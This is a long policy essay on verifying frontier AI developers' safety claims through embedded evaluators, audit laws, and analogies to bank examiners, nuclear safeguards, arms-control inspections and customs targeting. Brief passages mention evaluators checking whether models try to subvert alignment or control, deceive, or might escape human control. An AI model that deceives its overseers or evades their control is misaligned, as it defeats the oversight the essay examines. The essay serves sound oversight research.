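On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. The METR team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Sizov, 2026) describes the terms. The evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance,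 such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

This is a clear improvement on the earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR. The reviewers worked from the report alone, and Anthropic had the right to stop them publishing, although it redacted nothing.

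Deeper access let METR say more, though readers could check less of what it said. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to list what it could and could not discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

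That disagreement is some evidence that the evaluators were thinking for themselves. But outsiders must take the conclusion largely on trust, as investors do with an accountant's signed opinion, and the value of such an opinion depends on the signer's independence.

OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. On 16 November the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. If all six work full time, that is about a hundred person-weeks, compared with three in METR's first pilot at Anthropic. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

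The evaluators' access is limited. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's evaluators must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Even so, an employee with a complaint about management is the most likely to stay silent if management must be told before the conversation takes place.

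Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Its staff will see the models' raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each team member. Transluce says this level of access is not comparable to employee-like access.

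Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but a clause bars it from publishing results about such models. This removes much of the public benefit. The strongest reason for putting evaluators inside a developer is that outsiders can't see what happens to models before release, and the public report will contain nothing about that. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the managers responsible will read them.

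Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair. By early December, Anthropic had broadly begun to do what it promised, while OpenAI had arranged pilots that may or may not lead to what Altman pledged. Both companies could still withdraw, because no law requires them to host evaluators.

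### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on developers' own reports. As Kwon and Casper read them in January 2026, both require a yearly self-review of the company's safety framework and quarterly summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. The summaries do not cover the underlying evidence. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. California also protects certain employees who raise concerns, and New York requires developers to register. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for an independent party to verify what companies report.

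Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require yearly independent audits of whether large developers comply with the law. Charnock and colleagues note that the law requires these developers to publish a framework describing how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. The company therefore writes part of the document that shapes the audit, and an auditor could find full compliance with a framework that requires very little.

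The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators evaluate their models. But the model is the part of a company's safety work that outsiders could already examine best. Kwon and Casper found that the code requires a detailed report when a developer puts a model on the market, while the main document for internal systems is a general safety framework.

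Other American states are regulating the auditors first. A California law of September 2026, SB 813, lets organisations earn an official designation as independent verifiers but doesn't oblige any developer to hire one, as Kalkar and colleagues explain. A companion bill would require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has started a pilot in which the state can choose up to five independent verifiers to assess AI systems.

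One objection to all of these laws is that auditors may have little to verify yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standard safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather have the evidence made public than have evaluators judge it in private. Brundage and colleagues concede that there are no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing advanced AI.

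Cotra's argument is strongest against a verdict such as "the model is safe" and weaker against narrower findings. An auditor can establish whether monitoring covered every internal agent in June, or whether a manager overrode a failed test, without a settled science of AI risk. Audits could start with facts like these, and Illinois could require such audits before experts agree on harder questions.

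### Inspectors who stay

Amodei and Anthropic have compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators place in large banks. Charnock and colleagues describe that system and two others. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps staff permanently on site at institutions with assets above $500 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. The rule for meat plants is stricter, because nobody may slaughter or dress animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present.

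METR's team of six at Anthropic is larger than the minimum number of inspectors for one nuclear plant, but the bigger difference is in authority. Production stops if a meat inspector leaves the building, and a bank can't dismiss its examiners, but an evaluator at an AI company is there by invitation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's ability to publish its findings and embarrass the company has some value, but METR can't order the company to stop.

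The estimate for AAL-3 suggests that a continuous presence at an AI developer would cost several million dollars a year. An incident can cost much more. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in had temporarily slowed model development and caused it "great cost and delays to frontier research". A shortage of people probably limits oversight more than money does. METR is the main evaluator at Anthropic and one of the four at OpenAI, so a mistake or bias at this small nonprofit could affect the oversight of both companies.

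The usual objection to resident inspectors is that they lose their independence. Under American law, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work with an institution they supervised, and senior staff at an audit firm must wait a year before taking a senior financial post at a client. These rules show that legislators took the danger seriously, but not how often examiners go easy on a future employer. They also cover only jobs, not friendship or habit. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review the embedded staff's findings, which would help with both.

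In AI, evaluators can have ties to a developer's staff before their first day on site. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw. Applying a rule that strict in AI could leave too few qualified people, at least for now. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a compromise in which lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, while recent employees of AI companies may do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

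### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, and an auditor who reported violations could expect to lose the client.

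The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they no longer expected auditors to understate it.

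The experiment by Duflo and colleagues is strong evidence that auditors can produce false reports on a large scale when companies pick them, and that changing the auditors' incentives can correct this. It is weaker evidence about which change to copy, because the researchers changed several things at once. The random assignment, the repeated measurements and the accuracy bonus may each have contributed, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. A second technician can also check a measurement of chimney smoke, whereas two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is deceptive.

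Removing the fee is unlikely to be enough to make AI auditors independent. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. By that measure it already meets one of Brundage and colleagues' conditions for AAL-3, that the money come from somewhere other than the company under audit. But OpenAI chose Transluce, approves its staff and decides on its requests for access, and the two plan a larger assessment in early 2027. An evaluator that needs the company to let it return has a reason to be agreeable even if it is unpaid. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may fear losing future work or access after an unfavourable report.

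Assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would remove that fear, but it requires a large pool of interchangeable evaluators, which the AI field does not have. Kalkar and colleagues consider a common fund that would separate paying for evaluations from carrying them out. The fund would need a trusted body to run it, and a law or an agreement to make companies contribute. The repeated measurements would be easier to adopt. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests and reread the same logs, without the first team knowing in advance which tests would be checked.

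## What arms control does between inspections

Arms control inspectors have always had to account for the weeks and months when they are away. Most treaties combine three kinds of evidence. States declare what they have and where they keep it, inspectors visit and compare the declaration with what they find, and seals, cameras, satellites or resident staff provide evidence between visits.

The mix of evidence varies by treaty. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) describes how the early American-Soviet agreements relied on satellites alone, while later ones added declarations and visits. The bans on nuclear tests depend mainly on sensors, including a network of about 300 stations that detect distant explosions. The treaties that bar states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them use all three kinds of evidence and have the most developed system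 for monitoring between inspections.

### Nuclear safeguards step by step

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites since 1962. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and accept safeguards, which are the IAEA's checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA (2022) explains these checks in its *Safeguards Glossary*.

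The state begins by declaring all the nuclear material that the agreement covers. This first report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state also supplies the design of each facility and reports later changes, so that inspectors can work out where material could enter or leave.

Inspectors then verify the declaration by comparing the facility's records with the state's reports, counting and identifying items, and weighing or measuring some of them. They choose the sample size to give a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of finding a diversion of a given size. The actual chance is lower if the instruments sometimes fail to detect a defective item.

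How often they come back depends on how quickly somebody could turn the material into a bomb. The IAEA works with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which a bomb becomes possible, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It also estimates the time needed to convert each material into metal parts for a weapon:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
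|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months |

A yearly check would be almost useless as a warning for plutonium metal but might be nearly enough for natural uranium. The yearly and quarterly intervals in the AI laws described earlier do not appear to be based on any comparable estimate of how quickly harm could occur.

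Before leaving, inspectors seal containers and set up cameras and radiation detectors. Some seals are simple, with a unique number and markings that inspectors check later. Others contain a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. Inspectors have to examine the seal, how it is attached, and the container itself, because someone could cut through the container and leave the seal intact.

According to the American Nuclear Society, the IAEA had 24,800 seals and 1,563 cameras in place in one year, and its inspectors spent 13,612 days in the field covering 1,314 facilities and other locations. That is an average of about ten days per location, including travel and rest. For the rest of the year, the IAEA depends on its equipment and on what the state reports.

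People then have to review the record. Inspectors check some seals on site and take others back to headquarters, and analysts go through the camera footage. Some facilities send their data directly to the IAEA, and in the most advanced systems software compares what the operator declared with what the sensors registered. A broken seal does not prove that anyone took material, so inspectors measure the material again to check. Even continuous observation depends on periodic visits, because the equipment needs regular servicing. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* quotes the agency as warning that its devices in Iran could not go more than three months without it.

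The last element is access that the operator can't fully predict. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at facilities that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere, but it may make some of these visits without notice. At fuel fabrication plants, it combines random visits at short notice with "mailbox declarations", in which the operator keeps submitting figures on the plant's activity and so commits itself to them before it knows whether an inspector will come to check.

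Inspectors make some of these visits to counter known tricks. The IAEA's published list of concealment methods includes dummy fuel assemblies, which resemble the imitation servers in the Super Micro indictment, and borrowing material from another facility during an inspection. Inspectors can guard against borrowing by visiting several facilities at the same time, so that nobody can present the same material twice.

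### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors use seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that an item has not been moved or altered since it was last verified. This requires a trustworthy initial measurement, a way to recognise the item, and evidence covering the whole period since. An inspector who has all three can check the seal and rely on the original measurement instead of repeating it. This saves a lot of work, especially for items that are hard to open, such as welded casks of spent fuel.

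If there is a gap in the record, inspectors can no longer rely on the old measurement. They have to identify the item again, count what is there and measure its contents. This works if the material still exists and someone is willing to show it to them.

A later inspection can show what is present now, but not what happened while monitoring was off. Suppose a workshop makes machine parts while its camera is off. Inspectors can later count the parts they are shown, but they can't tell whether those are all the parts the workshop made. They have to reconstruct the missing period from production records supplied by the inspected party. Iran has deprived the IAEA of both kinds of knowledge, at different times.

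### Iran since 2021

Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more monitoring than ordinary safeguards require. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra measures. As a stopgap, Iran and the IAEA arranged for the agency's cameras to keep running, with the recordings kept in Iran under IAEA seal until the agreement was back in force. This meant the record could be preserved even while the IAEA could not view it.

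Camera surveillance in Iran proved fragile. In June 2021 an incident at a workshop in Karaj, which made parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, damaged some of the cameras. When inspectors examined the remains of one destroyed camera, its recording unit and storage medium were missing, Bloomberg (2021) reported. New cameras were not installed until December. In June 2022 the IAEA was not certain whether the workshop had made any parts during the gap (*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2022).

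Iran asked the IAEA to remove all 27 cameras that the agency had installed under the 2015 agreement, along with two other monitoring devices. The agency estimated that it might still be able to judge whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the recordings if the equipment was back within three to four weeks. After that, it would need much stricter measures.

Twelve weeks later, the IAEA's September report listed some of them. Iran would have to hand over all its records for the missing period, and the agency would have to make additional inspections and establish that the sealed recordings were complete and accurate. Even if all this went well, the agency expected "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had.

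During the same period, inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly and verified the uranium after the centrifuges had enriched it. The IAEA therefore still knew fairly well how much enriched uranium there was, even though it had lost track of the centrifuges. Continuity can be lost for some items and kept for others, and a single verdict on whether a country is "under monitoring" would have hidden that difference.

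Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. That September the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group, quoted the agency's latest report. The agency wrote that it had now lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium too, and that this "urgently needs to be addressed". It also wrote that it would not be able to restore the continuity of knowledge it had lost earlier, which included centrifuges and their parts. The difference makes sense because inspectors could in principle weigh the uranium again, but they cannot film past activity in the workshops.

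Inspectors have not yet been able to weigh Iran's enriched uranium. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the bombing began. By the IAEA's measure, that is about ten significant quantities, in a form that takes weeks to convert. In June 2026 the agency could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, and in the preceding months it could inspect only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. Commercial satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

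That month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the head of the IAEA expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. By 13 November inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it had been due to inspect on the day the bombing started. Iran's ambassador to the agency, quoted in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption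 was blaming the victim.

The IAEA doesn't know whether Iran has diverted the uranium, and none of this is evidence that it has. Apart from those at Karaj, the cameras didn't fail technically. They stopped because Iran's government wanted them out, which better engineering can't prevent. But the monitoring had one advantage over occasional visits, since the IAEA knew at once when it ended.

### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

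Inspections failed in a different way in Iraq. Before 1991 the IAEA's system focused on the facilities that states declared, and routine inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" within them. Iraq accepted these inspections while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere. According to Baker, Iraq nearly built a bomb, and the same system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities in other countries.

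More frequent visits, better seals or complete surprise would have made little difference, because inspectors would still have been checking the wrong places. The country did not need to stage anything at the sites they visited. Inspectors could have measured every kilogram correctly and still given the world a false picture of the country. A count of the chips in every declared data centre would likewise miss any chips held elsewhere.

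Governments responded by asking the IAEA to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, gives inspectors access to more places, normally with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a site, they can demand to see another building there within two hours. They can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for microscopic particles, which can reveal what a building was once used for. The agency relies partly on tips from national intelligence services to find out where to look.

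Baker found no known major failure of this stronger system, or of the strongest systems for arms limits and test bans. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited, because there were at most a few known attempts at serious violations and an undiscovered violation would not have been counted.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made one of them, the SS-20, and went on making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. Both were mobile, and mobile missiles are "by design, very hard to find" once they have left the factory (Arms Control Wonk, *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility*, 2009).

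The Americans therefore watched the exit at Votkinsk, where from July 1988 they could station up to thirty inspectors around the clock for up to thirteen years. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the arrangement. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. They could weigh and measure any wagon large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and use imaging equipment to measure the missile inside. The second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of an SS-25 was 3.07, so inspectors could tell the two apart by a difference of 20 centimetres. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile and have its canister opened. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

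The design limited the work of inspection and didn't require the Soviet Union to show the Americans how it built missiles. Inspectors quickly measured every large vehicle, and the plant couldn't know which canisters they would examine more closely.

The two sides still had disagreements. In March 1990 a missile left the plant during a dispute, an episode that The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) calls a rare low point. A joint commission in Geneva dealt with problems that came up at the gates.

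New START, which took effect in 2011 and limited long-range nuclear weapons, had no resident inspectors. The United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspection visits a year, with little more than a day's notice, and named the base only after the team had landed. They also exchanged detailed declarations and watched each other by satellite. Russia had to report when a new missile left the factory, and this notification replaced the thirty inspectors who had been stationed at the factory gate.

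This was a reasonable choice for most of what the treaty covered. Silos, submarines and bombers are large and few, and an extra one can't disappear in a day, so a visit in May can reveal a violation that began in March. But a mobile missile that leaves a factory unnoticed may never be seen again. A permanent watch is justified mainly where every violation has to pass through one narrow place and is unlikely to be found afterwards.

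Both treaties have ended. The INF inspections stopped in 2001, when the thirteen years were up. American monitors stayed at the Votkinsk gate until December 2009, but under START, the treaty on long-range weapons that preceded New START. The INF Treaty remained in force until 2019 without inspections of its own. The United States accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and formally withdrew in August 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America*. The accusation isn't a test of how well the INF inspections had worked, because the missile came after they had ended. New START visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

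### The chemical weapons inspection that nobody requests

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, any member state that suspects another of a violation can request a "challenge inspection" at short notice of any place on the other's territory, declared or not. In principle this closes the gap that Iraq exploited, but no state has ever requested one.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari offer an explanation in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* A challenge inspection begins when one government accuses another, and governments are reluctant to accuse a suspect that has a great power's support. An accuser might also have to reveal the source of its suspicion, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. In the deterrence condition, a thorough inspection makes d high, but if no government will ask for one, p and the product are both close to zero.

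The absence of challenge inspections has other possible explanations. The threat of a challenge may have deterred some violations, or routine inspections of declared chemical plants may have satisfied most members. We can't tell from the absence alone whether either is right. For comparison, Baker reports that nuclear inspectors at the IAEA investigate suspect sites much more often in states with an Additional Protocol, where the political bar is much lower. Under the protocol, the inspectorate can decide to go without any government making an accusation. Two treaties are a small sample, but they suggest that inspection rights get used when using them is routine.

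### What 33 treaties have in common

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for wider patterns in an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They distinguish between treaties whose members inspect each other and those that leave inspection to an institution, either a new one or an existing body such as the IAEA.

When a treaty has only two parties, they nearly always inspect each other, and institutions do the inspecting in only 4.9 per cent of cases. That share rises to 47.4 per cent in treaties with many parties. The obvious reason is that a hundred states can't all keep visiting one another. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

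Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The IAEA uses seals and cameras, and the nuclear test ban organisation uses sensors worldwide. States in bilateral treaties depend more on their own satellites and other intelligence. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with such surveillance, and all seven that forbid concealment from it, are in bilateral treaties.

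The size of these ratios is uncertain. There are only 99 mechanisms in total, so 4.9 per cent of the bilateral ones is at most four cases, and one more or fewer would change the ratio considerably. The pattern also doesn't establish that remote monitoring works better. Institutions may use it because they have no satellites and must cover over a thousand sites with limited staff. Two rival powers with excellent satellites and a few dozen bases to watch need it less. The data cover what negotiators agreed to, so they are good evidence of what states will accept but weak evidence of what catches violators.

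### Money, staff and secrets

This work is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. In recent years the IAEA has spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, and the entire budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has been about half that. Monitoring a single country more closely adds noticeably to the cost. In 2022 the IAEA put the annual cost of the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring in Iran at €9.8 million, of which €4.3 million came from voluntary contributions.

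Seals save inspectors' time. IAEA rules cap routine inspection of a reactor or a sealed store at 50 person-days a year. For a facility that handles large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a form people can work with, the cap is at least 450.

Staff costs are harder to cut. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that the OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and that inspectors there and at the IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000. The OPCW also makes its staff leave after seven years. This limits the familiarity that worries critics of resident inspectors, but it means the organisation keeps losing its most experienced staff.

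The largest drawback of verification is often that it exposes secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a war. If checking compliance would reveal too much about those weaknesses, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would prefer one.

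*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarises research, including work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, on why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. A missile silo is large, stays in place and has one purpose, so an outsider can count silos without learning much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it is full of legitimate commercial secrets. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspectorate, though ordinary political disputes also contributed.

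Negotiators sometimes reduce this trade-off to a number and bargain over it. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have settled real doubts, but they could also have been used for spying. Daley argues that both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not from the science. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

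Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for managed access, which means arrangements that protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help others build weapons. The state might, for example, cover some equipment or agree with inspectors on a route through the building. These arrangements must still let the IAEA do whatever is necessary for credible assurance that the site has no undeclared activity. At centrifuge plants, inspectors can enter the halls at short notice to look around, take samples and check seals, under rules meant to protect the machines' design.

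Under managed access, whoever decides what to cover also has some control over what the inspector sees, and staging requires that control. The arrangement at Votkinsk largely avoided this problem because inspectors only had to establish the size of an object in a wagon, which they could do without going inside. When inspectors need to know what goes on in a building, the two sides have to negotiate over each screen and locked door.

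States have nevertheless accepted more exposure than Coe and Vaynman's argument might suggest. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their civil nuclear facilities are, and that the two superpowers told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. States accepted this exposure gradually. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected whole national programmes, and the superpowers let inspectors count intermediate-range missiles before giving them access to long-range ones.

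## What customs services do when they can open few containers

Nuclear inspectors watch a limited number of sites, most of them declared by a government. Customs officers handle far more goods, sent by companies they may know nothing about. About 12 million shipping containers enter American ports each year. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used X-ray or gamma-ray scanners on about 2 per cent of sea containers in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025). Officers open fewer still, because they normally unpack a container only if the scan shows something odd. CBP therefore combines several weaker checks, some long before the container arrives and some long after it has left the port.

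### One container from factory to shop

Suppose a factory in Asia packs a container with furniture for an American shop, and someone there closes the doors with a seal. Since October 2008, the U.S. Code has required the seals on all containers bound for the United States to meet an international standard.

The seal on a container is weaker evidence than a seal used in nuclear inspections, because customs officers usually leave both packing and sealing to the shipper. An intact seal helps rule out a stranger adding drugs on the way, but the factory could have packed them before the container was sealed.

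The shipping line must send US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) its cargo list at least 24 hours before loading, and the importer adds ten more items of information, such as the country of origin. According to *Supply Chain Security* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, a computer program called the Automated Targeting System then checks the data against a set of weighted rules, including one for people with previous violations and another for missing addresses. The program adds up the weights of the rules that apply to get a score of low, medium or high risk. As with the IAEA's mailbox declarations, the shipping line and the importer commit themselves before they know whether anyone will check.

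Officers must review every shipment with a medium or high risk score, and must hold the high-risk ones for examination unless further research shows that the suspicion was mistaken. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2015) found that less than 1 per cent of sea shipments scored high between 2009 and 2013. Offices interpreted the permitted exceptions differently, so some may have held shipments unnecessarily and others may have waived required examinations.

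US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can act before the ship sails. It screens cargo from 61 foreign ports, which handled 72 per cent of US-bound cargo by volume in 2022, according to GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2022). If a container there looks dangerous, American officers ask local customs to scan it. If the local service refuses, CBP can examine the container on arrival or forbid the shipping line to load it.

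At the American port, officers scan the high-risk containers that nobody scanned abroad, along with some that CBP picks at random. If an image shows an anomaly, they unpack the container and search it by hand. Almost every container, whatever its risk score, also passes through a radiation detector before it leaves the port.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can still audit an importer after its goods have been delivered. Auditors compare what the importer declared with its invoices, payments and stock records, looking for signs of violations in shipments that nobody opened. Star Concord's *CBP seizures and penalties climb*, a freight company's summary of official figures, reports 465 audits in fiscal 2025, which brought in $235.5 million, or about $500,000 each. Late discovery does little harm when the violation is unpaid duty, because the government can still collect the money, but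 audits are much less useful against drugs or weapons.

### Testing the risk scores

All this depends on whether the scores identify the right containers. GAO's 2012 report contains a rare public measurement of this. Of the shipments in which an examination revealed a potential threat, 6.3 per cent had scored high, compared with 3.6 per cent of the examined shipments that turned out to be harmless. A potentially threatening shipment was therefore only about 1.75 times as likely to have scored high as a harmless one.

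The true figure may be worse. CBP examines nearly all high-risk shipments but few others, so the threats it never found were probably mostly in shipments with low or medium scores. But the scores are meant to find terrorist weapons, and nobody has ever found a weapon of mass destruction in a cargo container, so CBP had to measure them against more ordinary finds. Officers also use the score only as a starting point for their own research, which is one way they find threats in shipments that scored low.

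Random selection is the best way to find out what the risk scores miss. Suppose officers open 2,000 low-risk containers at random and find contraband in four. That suggests a rate of about 0.2 per cent, or 20,000 containers in every ten million. Officers could open every high-risk container for years without learning this. Random selection also leaves some risk of inspection for smugglers who have learned to look ordinary.

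CBP has been slow to use random examinations to test its targeting. In 2004 GAO found that it had not fully set them up. A consulting firm gave CBP a method for comparing its targeting scores with random selection in 2006, but after introducing new rules in early 2011, CBP waited about 18 months to measure how well they worked. In September 2025 GAO reported that CBP still had not clearly defined or reported results for two of its three main measures of scanner performance, those covering inspection rates and cargo examinations.

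### Trusted traders

Customs services can also save effort by vetting companies. In the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), which CBP started in November 2001, companies take on security duties in return for fewer examinations and faster processing. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports almost 11,000 members. Members accounted for more than half of American imports by value in fiscal 2023.

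A member must assess its own risks, screen its staff and business partners, control who handles its seals and investigate any incident. CBP admits a company to Tier 1 after reviewing its documents, and moves it to Tier 2 after specialists confirm that it follows the practices it described. Tier 3 is for companies that exceed the minimum requirements. A higher tier can lower the risk score of the company's shipments. CBP revalidates members periodically.

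The European Union and many other customs authorities run similar programmes, whose members they call authorised economic operators. CBP has agreements with the EU, Japan, Canada and others under which each side accepts the other's validations. This saves companies a second inspection, but two customs services may then rely on the same inspection, even if it was done poorly.

GAO found that 480 CTPAT members were involved in about 2,200 security incidents, such as drug seizures, in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. That was only about 1 per cent of all incidents in the cargo supply chain, although members handle half of all imports. This low share is weak evidence that members are safer than other companies. CBP examines members' cargo less often, so it has fewer chances to find anything. Express delivery companies accounted for 81 per cent of all incidents, which makes the total a poor basis for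 judging container shipping. CBP's log also left out incidents that its field offices discovered or that members reported themselves.

The evidence is better on what CBP does after an incident. Its guidance requires a full review every time, but staff carried out only 35 for the 2,200 incidents. In September 2021 officers seized prescription medicine in a shipment involving an air carrier in the programme. CBP decided against a review and gave no reason. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it the following April, and by the end of September it had been involved in another 76, including one on the day it was reinstated.

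A staff shortage probably explains some of this. The programme had 157 employees in 2025, or one for every 70 members. The pandemic also stopped in-person visits from March 2020 until April 2022, and CBP cleared part of the backlog by revalidating companies over video. But the problem predates the pandemic. GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) has the phrase "Reduced Scrutiny with Limited Assurance of Improved Security" in its full title.

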